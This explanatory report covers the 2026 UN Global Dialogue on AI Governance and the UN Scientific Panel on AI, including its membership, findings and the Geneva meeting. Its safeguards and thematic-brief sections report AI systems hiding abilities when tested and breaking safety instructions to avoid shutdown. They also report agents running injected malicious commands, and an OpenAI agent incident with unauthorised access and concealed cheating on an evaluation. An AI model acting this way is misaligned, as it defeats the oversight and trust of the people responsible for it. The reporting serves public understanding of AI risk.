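Human oversight moved to the session on human rights, which suits cases such as a benefits office that lets software reject claims. But oversight also concerns whether people can stop an AI system that behaves unexpectedly, which is a safety issue. The draft timetable scheduled the human rights and safety sessions at the same time, so nobody could follow the discussion of oversight in both.

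The Co-Chairs also added the word "opportunities". Paragraph 4 refers to the "implications" of AI, while the first cluster covers "opportunities and implications". The change probably helped governments that see AI mainly as a chance for growth feel that the meeting was for them.

Only two titles changed between the draft and the version on the UN page in May. The first cluster's title had referred to "societal, cultural and economic dimensions" and now listed all six kinds of implication in the resolution. In the third, "responsible and interoperable approaches" became "interoperability and compatibility of approaches". Both changes brought the titles closer to language that every government had already accepted, which is how the UN usually settles disputes over wording.

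### Session chairs, travel money and registration

The Co-Chairs then looked for one government and one stakeholder to lead each of the four sessions. This gave companies, academics and civil society a more prominent role than the resolution required. Governments had to nominate a minister, a head of government or another high-level representative, and stakeholders a senior figure with relevant expertise. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that those selected would also help design the discussions. The UN moved the nomination deadline to 28 May, which left those selected less than six weeks to help with the design.

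The United Nations' *FAQ* lists four donors that contributed to travel support for participants from developing countries: the ASEAN Foundation, the Slovak foreign ministry and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. None is a technology company, so the resolution's lack of rules on corporate donors did not affect this part of the budget in 2026. The *FAQ* does not give the amounts or the number of people the money helped.

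Registration closed on 25 June, and stakeholders needed accreditation. Individuals could answer the questionnaire, but Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* noted that nobody could attend solely in a personal capacity.

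## The Scientific Panel and its first report

The Panel published its report six days after registration closed for the Geneva meeting, where it was due to present it. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly had asked the Panel for one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it should help governments understand a problem without telling them what to do about it. The Panel may also publish thematic briefs on single subjects when it sees a need. All of this work must draw on existing research, so the Panel has no mandate to test AI models itself.

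The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Members must update the disclosures of interests they made as candidates, but the Assembly did not require anyone to publish them. At least one member, Joëlle Barral, works for a leading AI developer; the Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* identifies her as an executive at Google DeepMind. Excluding people like her would have deprived the Panel of much of the available expertise, but outsiders could judge its independence better if they could read the disclosures.

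The panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The two ambassadors run the Dialogue, and the panel's co-chairs have no role in running it.

### Choosing the 40 members

The Secretary-General launched an open call and picked his 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Sorting them by the UN's regional groups gives this distribution:

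| Regional group | UN member states | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 |

Western countries have 15% of the votes in the Assembly and 38% of the seats on the Panel. The Panel is much more geographically balanced than most expert groups on AI, but it is far from the equal regional shares in the first draft of the resolution. The Assembly had asked for both "balanced geographic representation" and "outstanding expertise", and the Secretary-General had to compromise between them.

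The General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the Panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. According to the United Nations press record, the American delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and framed the issue as one of sovereignty. Two Americans still serve on the Panel because its members do not represent their governments.

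Ukraine's objection was much narrower. Its delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one person without opposing the other 39, and it abstained.

The British delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China's delegate wanted them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

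### Three months and more than 60 meetings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The members held a three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online. They reviewed published studies, company documents and statistics, and the report lists 386 references. Staff from the United Nations University helped draft the report and answered to the members on its content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic body, contributed money or services.

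The report reflects a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The British delegate had asked for an explanation of how members settled disagreements, but the report's account of the process lists the meetings without giving one. Wider consultation with outside experts was to follow.

The haste led to some mistakes. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy makes a claim only about the United States, where roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The Panel also repeats a UN trade report's statement that 118 countries are "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". This figure almost certainly comes from the Advisory Body's 2024 count, which covered only seven initiatives outside the UN. These mistakes don't affect the main findings, but an outside reviewer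 would probably have caught them.

### What the members found

The Panel divides its findings into seven domains, from AI science to governance. It reports very fast progress on tests of AI ability:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that researchers wrote to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
- On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models went from 36% in 2023 to around 95%.
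- On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the leading score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The members also cite a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. They warn that test scores can be misleading because a model may have memorised published answers. Once most models score near 100%, a test also no longer shows which ones are better.

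Control over AI is highly concentrated. In 2025, companies produced 91% of notable AI models. The United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. Private firms in two countries therefore make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The Panel uses "AI divide" to mean mainly the gap in who can shape, inspect or adapt AI systems, and less the gap in who can use a chatbot.

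The members argue that access to AI brings little benefit on its own. AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and it prevented harm because clinics were already there to treat the patients it identified. In a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved it by 127%. When the researchers later tested the students without help, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected from their practice, while the tutoring version largely avoided the problem. The experiment is some of the best evidence in the report because it was randomised and separates the effect of design from the effect of access.

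The report is also often specific about harms. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. In experiments, additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that could kill a patient and that tests in English would not reveal.

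### Why the Panel distrusts current safeguards

On its page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN describes the "central warning" as being that safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Press coverage followed that emphasis. Le Poidevin's Reuters article opened with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm.

Much of the argument concerns testing. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may then behave better than usual or hide a dangerous ability. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see data developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors check before the public uses them.

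After releasing a model, a company can monitor users and cut them off if it keeps the model on its own servers, although the members consider even these measures "currently insufficient". If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can do almost nothing about misuse. AI agents are also vulnerable to attackers who hide instructions in documents or code. Such attacks got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

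The members' most serious claim is that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. They relied mostly on laboratory experiments, including some in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The governance chapter cites only a 2015 paper for the claim, published long before today's agents existed. A sceptical government could fairly have asked for a newer source, although it is hard to cite a study for the absence of a solution.

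The report also describes partial remedies. Researchers can study a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, though outsiders need much deeper access than companies usually give. Governments can collect reports of serious incidents, as the EU will require for high-risk systems, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already run incident databases. Governments had dropped incident reporting from the Advisory Body's plan, but the Panel's scientists raised it again.

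### What the Panel declined to say

Military AI is outside the Panel's mandate. The members applied the exclusion to malicious uses of chemical and biological technology as well, insofar as these concern the military domain. For civilian AI, they listed subjects on which the evidence does not yet allow confident conclusions:

| Subject | What the evidence shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
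| Productivity | Clear gains on well-defined tasks; forecasts range from under 1% extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output | Whether the gains will add up across an economy |
| Jobs | Roughly 15% relative decline for American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations; almost no effect in Denmark | The overall effect on work and wages |
| Biological and chemical misuse | AI lowers the expertise that an attacker needs | The size of the risk, and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
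| Environment | Rising use of energy, water and minerals | Comparable measurements over the whole life of AI systems |
| Governance | Over 40 types of instrument in use | Which of them work |
| Society | Documented individual harms | The cumulative effect on trust and democracy |

The last two rows matter most for a meeting on governance. Delegates would not have learned from the report which country's rules to copy.

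Members kept less strictly to their promise not to prescribe policy. They write that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that agentic AI "demands action". They call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. More awkwardly, they start from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this kind, a political judgement that the United States disputes. According to UN News (2026), Guterres went further at the launch, telling governments "do not wait". He can say that as Secretary-General, but governments that dislike the advice may trust the science less because of it.

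### The first thematic brief

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during internal testing its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Panel made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, which it released as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September, while world leaders gathered in New York. The members had planned briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but they were free to respond to events.

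In the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. A misaligned goal is one that the system's users or developers did not intend. He says all three have come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, gained unauthorised access to the internet and concealed their attempts to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation.

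According to extracts in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. Making a system more capable usually helps if it gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge, but can make things worse if it is competently pursuing the wrong goal, because it will pursue that goal more effectively. The members conclude that stopping this incident does not prove that people can keep control of agents in general. They do not predict a severe loss of control, but they do not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

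*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel turned a company's negligence into a technical mystery and neglected established corporate liability. The paper also criticises the choice of case and the Panel's opacity. Its criticism of the framing is only partly fair. The brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, all of which were OpenAI's responsibility, and the press release gives neglected cybersecurity as the "immediate lesson". But the release then describes the way developers train agents as the more serious concern.

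Both explanations can be true. An agent may learn to cheat in training, and a company may still be at fault for running it in a test environment it could escape. The emphasis matters because researchers would have to improve training methods, while legislators and courts would have to deal with liability. A panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy will find training methods much easier to discuss than liability.

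The members were careful about tone when they presented the brief. A former Anthropic employee had recently said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times, and Ressa also criticised the apocalyptic language. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, which he said experts still disagree about.

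### The International AI Safety Report and the climate panel

Bengio also leads a second international assessment, which governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026, five months before the Panel's report. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Its secretariat is at the UK's AI Security Institute. The report covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, whereas the UN Panel also assesses development, jobs, languages, human rights and specialised AI tools.

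The Panel's report and the Safety Report overlap considerably on safety. The Panel took one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", from the Safety Report, which it cites repeatedly. The dilemma is that governments must either act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. On the risks of advanced AI, the Panel has so far added more legitimacy than new analysis, since 193 governments were entitled to vote on its members. Its main original contribution in July was to cover a broader range of topics. Having the same person in charge of both reports reduces the risk of contradictory messages, but it also makes their warnings less independent than they appear.

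The Scientific Panel also resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the Advisory Body and the Group of 77 both had in mind. Both panels assess existing research without doing their own, and both promise to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They exist partly so that governments can argue about what to do without first arguing about the facts. The IPCC has served this purpose well enough that governments with opposed climate policies cite the same reports.

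But the IPCC gets much of its authority from having its member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. Nobody outside the AI Panel approves its text. This gives the scientists more freedom and lets them respond to an incident within weeks, whereas a full IPCC assessment takes five years or more, but it also lets governments ignore the findings without consequence.

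The evidence also differs, because climate scientists can mostly share their measurements, while the companies that build advanced AI own much of the best evidence about it. A government plenary like the IPCC's would not have fixed that, and it would have slowed the work in a field where test results go out of date in months. The Assembly was probably right to choose speed, but it should not expect the Panel's findings to bind governments politically as the IPCC's sometimes do.

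### How the findings reach the Dialogue

The Panel has two formal ways to reach governments. Its co-chairs present the yearly report at the Dialogue, and up to twice a year they can update the General Assembly and hear delegates' views. Governments do not have to respond to the findings in either place. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs decide what goes in their summary and could leave out the Panel's conclusions.

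Timing weakened the first presentation. The report came out on a Wednesday and the Geneva meeting began the following Monday, so delegations had two full working days to study it and get instructions from their capitals. The UN offered the executive summary in its six official languages, but the full report only in English and French. A foreign ministry with an AI department could cope with these limits, but a small ministry probably read the summary at most.

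The most serious gap is in paragraph 8 of the resolution, where the UN General Assembly listed earlier summaries and stakeholders' contributions among the inputs to the common understandings, but not the Panel's report. The Co-Chairs can still use the report, and could treat it as a contribution, but a government that dislikes a finding can argue that the text gives the report no special standing. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation has proposed ways to connect the report to the common understandings.

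The Dialogue's link to the Panel is also loose. The Panel's members promise to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and say they are ready for "new tasks as set by Member States". The resolution has no procedure for setting such tasks, and a request could threaten the scientists' independence if the government making it wanted a particular answer.

Findings can reach politics without the Dialogue. On the day the Panel released its brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". dpa-AFX reports that Guterres welcomed both documents and noted the declaration's call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The declaration can hardly have been a response to a brief released the same day, and growing alarm over the incident probably explains both. Still, the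 governments that wanted to act agreed on a text among themselves, which they could word more strongly than anything 193 states would accept.

The Panel's next annual report, which the United Nations (2026) describes as the first comprehensive one, is due in time for the New York meeting on 3–4 May 2027. If Williams and Cha begin consulting governments before the report appears, delegates will have to work from the July 2026 report and the briefs. The July report's benchmark results end in spring 2026. Its evidence on loss of control comes mostly from laboratory experiments and predates OpenAI's disclosure of a real case later in July.

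## The Geneva meeting, 6–7 July 2026

The first Dialogue took place at Palexpo, a convention centre in Geneva, in the same week as ITU's AI for Good summit and the annual forum of the World Summit on the Information Society. López and Tammsaar had to fit government statements, the Panel's report and all four thematic clusters into two days. Converted to Geneva time, the programme looked like this:

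| Date | Time | Session |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | 8:20–9:30 | Opening ceremony |
| | 9:30–10:30 | Presentation of the Panel's report |
| | 10:30–12:30 | Government statements |
| | 12:30–13:30 | Plenary with companies, academics and civil society |
| | 15:00–17:00 | Cluster 1 (opportunities and implications) and cluster 2 (AI divides), in parallel |
| 7 July | 9:00–12:00 | Cluster 3 (safe, secure and trustworthy AI) and cluster 4 (human rights), in parallel |
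| | 13:30–15:00 | Panel discussion on existing AI governance initiatives |
| | 15:00–16:30 | Government statements, continued |
| | 16:30–18:00 | "Dialogue of Dialogues" |
| | 18:00–18:30 | Closing ceremony |

Governments had three and a half hours for their statements, an hour more than in the draft plan. That was still less than a minute and a half for each of the 163 delegations, so the Co-Chairs invited them to email their statements for publication on the UN's website. Companies, academics and civil society had one hour of plenary time on the first day, but they also spoke on panels and helped chair the clusters.

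### How many people came

The published attendance figures differ by more than a thousand people. In their September 2026 summary, the Co-Chairs counted over 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk! gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, citing the UN's FAQ page.

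The higher number most likely counts people who registered, and the lower one people who came. On the opening morning, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that more than 4,000 people "have registered" and that more than 170 countries were represented, according to the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. At a press conference a few hours later, Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,000 participants from 1,800 entities, as the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026) records. Neither man could yet have known how many people would attend over the two days. If this explanation is right, up to 29% of those who registered did not attend, which would not be surprising for a meeting that many could reach only by an expensive flight.

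The country counts may also differ because a country can be "represented" by a university or a company even if its government sends nobody, whereas the Co-Chairs counted delegations. The Co-Chairs' figures are safer to use because they came later and the organisers had no reason to make their own meeting look smaller. Richardson, who attended, estimated about 100 countries in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*, but that figure is almost certainly too low.

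The room was full in any case. The organisers sent delegates without a seat to overflow rooms, where they could watch on screens.

### The opening speeches

The meeting began with a ten-minute performance by the composer Gadi Sassoon, who used AI agents and robots. López then said that Geneva should be a point of departure. Tammsaar hoped that the Dialogue would be a "San Francisco moment for AI", a reference to the 1945 conference at which governments agreed on the UN Charter. CUTS International's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a bulletin on the first day, names two other diplomats as the Co-Chairs, but the UN's transcript and press release show that López and Tammsaar presided.

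Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, set out four priorities:

- Safety. Governments should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of testing them.
- Red lines. AI must never entrench discrimination, and in justice, healthcare and policing a human must make the decision and answer for it.
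- Capacity. Governments should support a network of training centres, for which more than 20 states had already nominated institutions, and a Global Fund for AI.
- Transparency. Major AI companies should disclose the carbon, water and land that their systems use, and run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

He also called for an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules. Companies should not offer AI to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. They should not let their systems generate sexual images of children, and should detect, report and remove such images. If a child is in distress, the system should stop and connect the child to a real person. The rules are unusually clear for a UN speech, but the pledge would be voluntary and depends on companies rather than the governments he was addressing.

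L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) led with the UN Secretary-General's warning against "vibe-coding", which means letting AI write software without looking closely at the result.

In her speech, Baerbock answered governments that doubted whether the UN should deal with AI at all. She quoted the Charter, which commits members to cooperate on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems, and said the answer was there. She did not name the United States, whose delegate had called the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach five months earlier. Her argument counters the claim that the UN has no mandate, but it does not address the American view that common rules on AI would do harm, whoever wrote them.

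In what may be the most consequential announcement of the morning, Khaled El-Enany, UNESCO's director-general, said that UNESCO was starting to consider a new global instrument to protect children and young people in the age of AI. UNESCO's members could adopt such a text without waiting for the General Assembly or the Dialogue, as they did with the 2021 Recommendation.

### Bengio and Ressa present the report

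Bengio told delegates that the Panel had made no policy recommendations because that "will be your role to play". He then said, as a personal opinion, that commercial and geopolitical interests were largely setting the speed and direction of AI. He called this path "seriously dangerous" and urged governments to "wake up". Because he was co-chair of the Panel and was speaking during the official presentation, some delegates would have found it hard to separate his opinion from the Panel's.

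Ressa said that 40 people had agreed on one text by requiring the most evidence for the most contested findings, so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She chose three cases from the findings that diplomats could follow without technical knowledge: medical mistranslations in Tigrinya, a 27-year-old flaw that an AI model found in an operating system known for its security, and a 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversation with a chatbot.

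### What governments wanted

According to ITU, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the written submissions before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first. The plenary statements followed the same pattern, although delegates from rich countries spoke more about safety than those from poorer countries. The long list of speakers ran into the second afternoon, when Germany, the European Union and the Maldives spoke.

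Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China (G77), which called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group wanted capacity-building as a permanent part of international cooperation, working arrangements for voluntary finance, a Dialogue that leads to partnerships and technical help, and better coordination among UN bodies. It asked that capacity-building go beyond isolated training courses to strengthen universities, regulators and research centres. It also wanted member states to remain "at the centre of this process", with respect for their sovereignty and "policy space", meaning freedom to choose their own rules.

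The group hoped that the Dialogue would become the "principal United Nations platform" on AI governance and not just "another annual meeting". It proposed judging success by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology. This is a fair test of UN AI policy as a whole, but a hard one for a two-day meeting with no budget. The South Centre, which advises developing countries, used nearly the same opening words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It added a more specific worry that developing countries may come to depend on foreign AI systems that companies have trained on those countries' own data.

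Roberto Viola of the European Commission delivered the European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The EU described its approach as "grounded in international human rights law" and said it legislates to intervene only where risks are too high. It asked for a common scientific baseline to prevent a race to the bottom on safety, and for timely exchange of information about the most advanced AI. It would judge the Dialogue by whether participants were willing to keep working together "in structured and transparent ways", a much easier test than the one the G77 proposed.

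Viola left two of the EU's more pointed remarks out of his speech, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, probably because he was short of time. He omitted the written statement's warning that generative AI threatens to replace the artists and journalists whose work it draws on, without paying them adequately, and its demand that the Panel work "free of any external pressure or influence".

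Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, backed the EU statement and spoke mostly about safety "by design", meaning that developers should build in safeguards from the start. He announced that Germany would set up a National AI Safety and Security Institute to evaluate advanced systems and advise the government. He insisted that industry, academics and civil society, especially those from underrepresented regions, have a meaningful role. The G77 also recognised other participants, but put member states at the centre.

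China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke on AI divides on the first day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026) gives an official paraphrase of his remarks. He wanted the UN to be the "main channel", as Ma had in New York the previous September, and defined digital sovereignty as every country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". This was almost certainly a criticism of American efforts to keep other countries from buying Chinese technology, but the definition would also let a country refuse Chinese products without explaining why.

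Jia also invited everyone to a conference on AI in Shanghai later that month. There, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States about AI adoption, economic growth and ways of using AI that preserve liberty. She ranked well below the 60 or so ministers who attended.

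Even so, her presence was a change. The United States had stayed away from the launch in September 2025, as CSIS reported, although Microsoft and Meta had both joined it. In February, when the Dialogue had held only its launch, Kratsios accused it of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A few weeks before Geneva, the State Department's Jacob Helberg said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he was open to working with other countries on some security problems, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Sending an adviser to Geneva is consistent with that position, since it allowed the government to hear others' plans and argue for its own approach without endorsing the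 forum.

The United States had also been gathering supporters elsewhere. At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, it signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth with 34 other countries. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany, Costa Rica and El Salvador, joined Pax Silica, the US initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. López, who opened the Geneva meeting ten days later, is from El Salvador. These governments evidently saw no conflict between working with Washington on supply chains and joining the wider talks in Geneva.

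The Maldives' minister said that access to public services in his country, which has about half a million people on a thousand islands, should not depend on distance from the capital. He asked for investment in data systems and institutions before applications, for long-term capacity-building, and for interoperability, so that a small government can add tools step by step. He also asked the countries that lead in AI to build it "as a bridge, not as a wall". The Maldives had completed an AI readiness assessment with UNESCO, which he called the first in South Asia.

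Indonesia's minister summed up the demand of many developing countries as "capacity before compliance". On this view, help has to come first, because a government without trained regulators or computing power cannot enforce rules about testing AI. But companies already sell AI in countries that have no capacity to regulate it, and people there need some protection in the meantime. Indonesia itself did not wait, and in 2025 its government adopted a regulation that delays children's access to high-risk platforms until they are 16. The minister said that platforms had since deactivated 5 million accounts.

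### The words missing from the G77 statement

The G77's statement did not mention human rights. An analysis on EJIL: Talk! noted this and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". The analysis concludes that governments are divided over whether the world needs an approach based on human rights.

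The omission in the G77 text was probably deliberate. The group listed transparency, accountability, human oversight, safeguards against bias and respect for international law as essential, which covers almost everything in the Dialogue's fourth cluster except its main subject. The closing phrases differ in a similar way. The EU wanted technology to serve humanity while "leaving no one behind", and the G77 wanted AI to leave "no country behind".

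The omission does not mean that the group's members reject human rights in AI governance. Uruguay, which read out the group's statement, referred to human rights law in its own. Indonesia, another member, said that human rights must remain "at the heart of AI governance". The G77 had also joined the consensus on resolution 79/325, in which respect for human rights is one of the seven themes. Japan, a democracy that belongs to the G7, also left out the words "human rights", so their absence is weak evidence of a government's views.

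A better explanation is that a joint statement contains only what every member will accept. The G77 has over 130 members with very different political systems, and China, which aligns itself with the group, generally prefers to talk about development and sovereignty. G77 members therefore probably disagree with one another as well as with the EU. Some could support stronger language if they spoke for themselves, as Uruguay did. The EU would have other allies too. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that the coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, issued a joint statement with stakeholders calling for AI governance based on human rights law.

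### Clusters 1 and 2: work, culture and money

On the first afternoon, delegates had to choose between two simultaneous discussions. One was about the opportunities AI offers and its effects on society, and the other was about how to help countries that lack computing power and skills. Governments also raised these subjects in the plenary, where they made some of their most specific proposals.

On work and education, Chile's science minister proposed that governments treat education as continuous, put more emphasis on technical training, and agree on which AI standards and certificates to take seriously. She had in mind Chile's northern mines, where driverless trucks already work. Wildberger said only that the labour market of the future needed "new answers". Business groups made a similar request to Chile's in AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026),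 which called for supportive policies to close gaps in skills and infrastructure and to widen access to computing power and data.

Children were the other social question on which speakers had specific ideas. Besides Guterres's pledge and UNESCO's planned instrument, World Vision's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026) presented a joint statement in which child rights organisations, academics and civil society groups asked governments to go beyond commitments and pass regulation designed around children. The subject probably attracted so many proposals because hardly any government wants to defend chatbots that harm children, and the rules can be simple.

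The debate about AI divides was mainly about money, and speakers suggested several sources for it. Guterres promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for the Global Fund, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He called public spending on AI capacity in developing countries a "rounding error" compared with last year's private investment in AI infrastructure, which was almost half a trillion dollars. He gave no amount or starting date for the fund, and a Swiss reporter asked about both at the press conference that day.

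The G77 wanted voluntary financing to become a regular part of AI governance, and Indonesia asked for access to cloud computing and help with AI in local languages. Chad's minister called for "differentiated collaboration" that takes account of what each country can afford. On the second day, a speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank recommended blended finance, in which public or development money takes on part of the risk to attract private investors. This is the most practical of the four ideas, because development banks already do it. It suits projects that can earn money, such as data centres and fibre cables, much better than the training of regulators.

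### Cluster 3: can countries' safety rules fit together?

The third cluster has the best record of concrete proposals. Its co-chairs were a Costa Rican government representative and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, academics and civil society. The Costa Rican co-chair said that "the world does not need more AI principles" but needs a common way to prove that people are applying the ones it has.

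She called her plan "minimal viable interoperability". Besides the shared terminology and incident reporting that she wanted before the 2027 Dialogue, it included comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and tests of AI models in many languages. Countries could introduce these at their own pace, and would later recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates. She also wanted rules for AI agents that would let an authority verify who an agent is acting for and withdraw its permissions.

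Finlay proposed three steps for the coming year. Researchers would connect the Panel's work with other safety reports and with the government institutes that test AI. Companies would disclose more, and outside evaluators would check the disclosures. Everyone would then measure progress against a shared baseline of good practice, including existing human rights frameworks. Her organisation had just announced a public website, the Global AI Progress Hub, for the third step.

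Five speakers then discussed how hard it is to make rules compatible, in a 25-minute panel moderated by Virginia Dignum, who held them to three minutes each. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said Japan had been working with Singapore and other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to compare the G7's Hiroshima framework with the ASEAN framework for advanced AI models. He said they had found some gaps but many more similarities. He attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences and suggested that other pairs of countries or regions make the same comparison.

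Infosys, an Indian company that provides IT services around the world, has to comply with many sets of rules at once. Syed Ahmed of Infosys said his team had tried to build an AI model that would match the requirements of one set to those of another, but it was harder than they expected. For example, both the EU's AI Act and the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) require transparency. As he described it, the ISO standard requires a company to be able to explain how its model works, while the EU's law requires it to keep evidence such as system logs, so a company could satisfy one and fail the other.

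The two accounts are compatible, because Iida was comparing broad frameworks and Ahmed detailed obligations. Governments easily agree on principles, but the costs to companies come from individual checks. Ahmed's experience is also a warning for Costa Rica's plan, which begins with shared terminology. Ahmed told the session that a shared list of terms was "not going to cut it" and asked participants to invest in a detailed map that links each requirement in one set of rules to its equivalents in the others. That would take years of specialist work, which the Dialogue could encourage but not do, since it has no experts of its own.

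Gill also offered an idea that is easier to start. Some regulators run "sandboxes", in which companies test a new system under supervision before releasing it widely. He suggested connecting sandboxes in different countries so that regulators could run joint trials and share the results. The idea had support in the plenary that afternoon, according to United Nations transcripts. Chile proposed a multilateral network of sandboxes under common rules, and Thailand's minister invited all member states to use his country as a testing ground for AI governance.

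Joint testing was one of the few ideas that speakers with quite different interests reached independently. Two regulators can begin on their own, without a treaty or agreement among 193 governments. The benefit would be limited at first, because regulators use sandboxes mostly for particular products and not for the most powerful general models, which developers train and test in their own data centres.

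### Cluster 4: surveillance and human decisions

Next door, participants discussed human rights. The clearest demands came from Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026). Access Now is an international organisation that campaigns for digital rights, and its policy analyst Franco Giandana Gigena asked for two measures that would restrict governments as well as companies:

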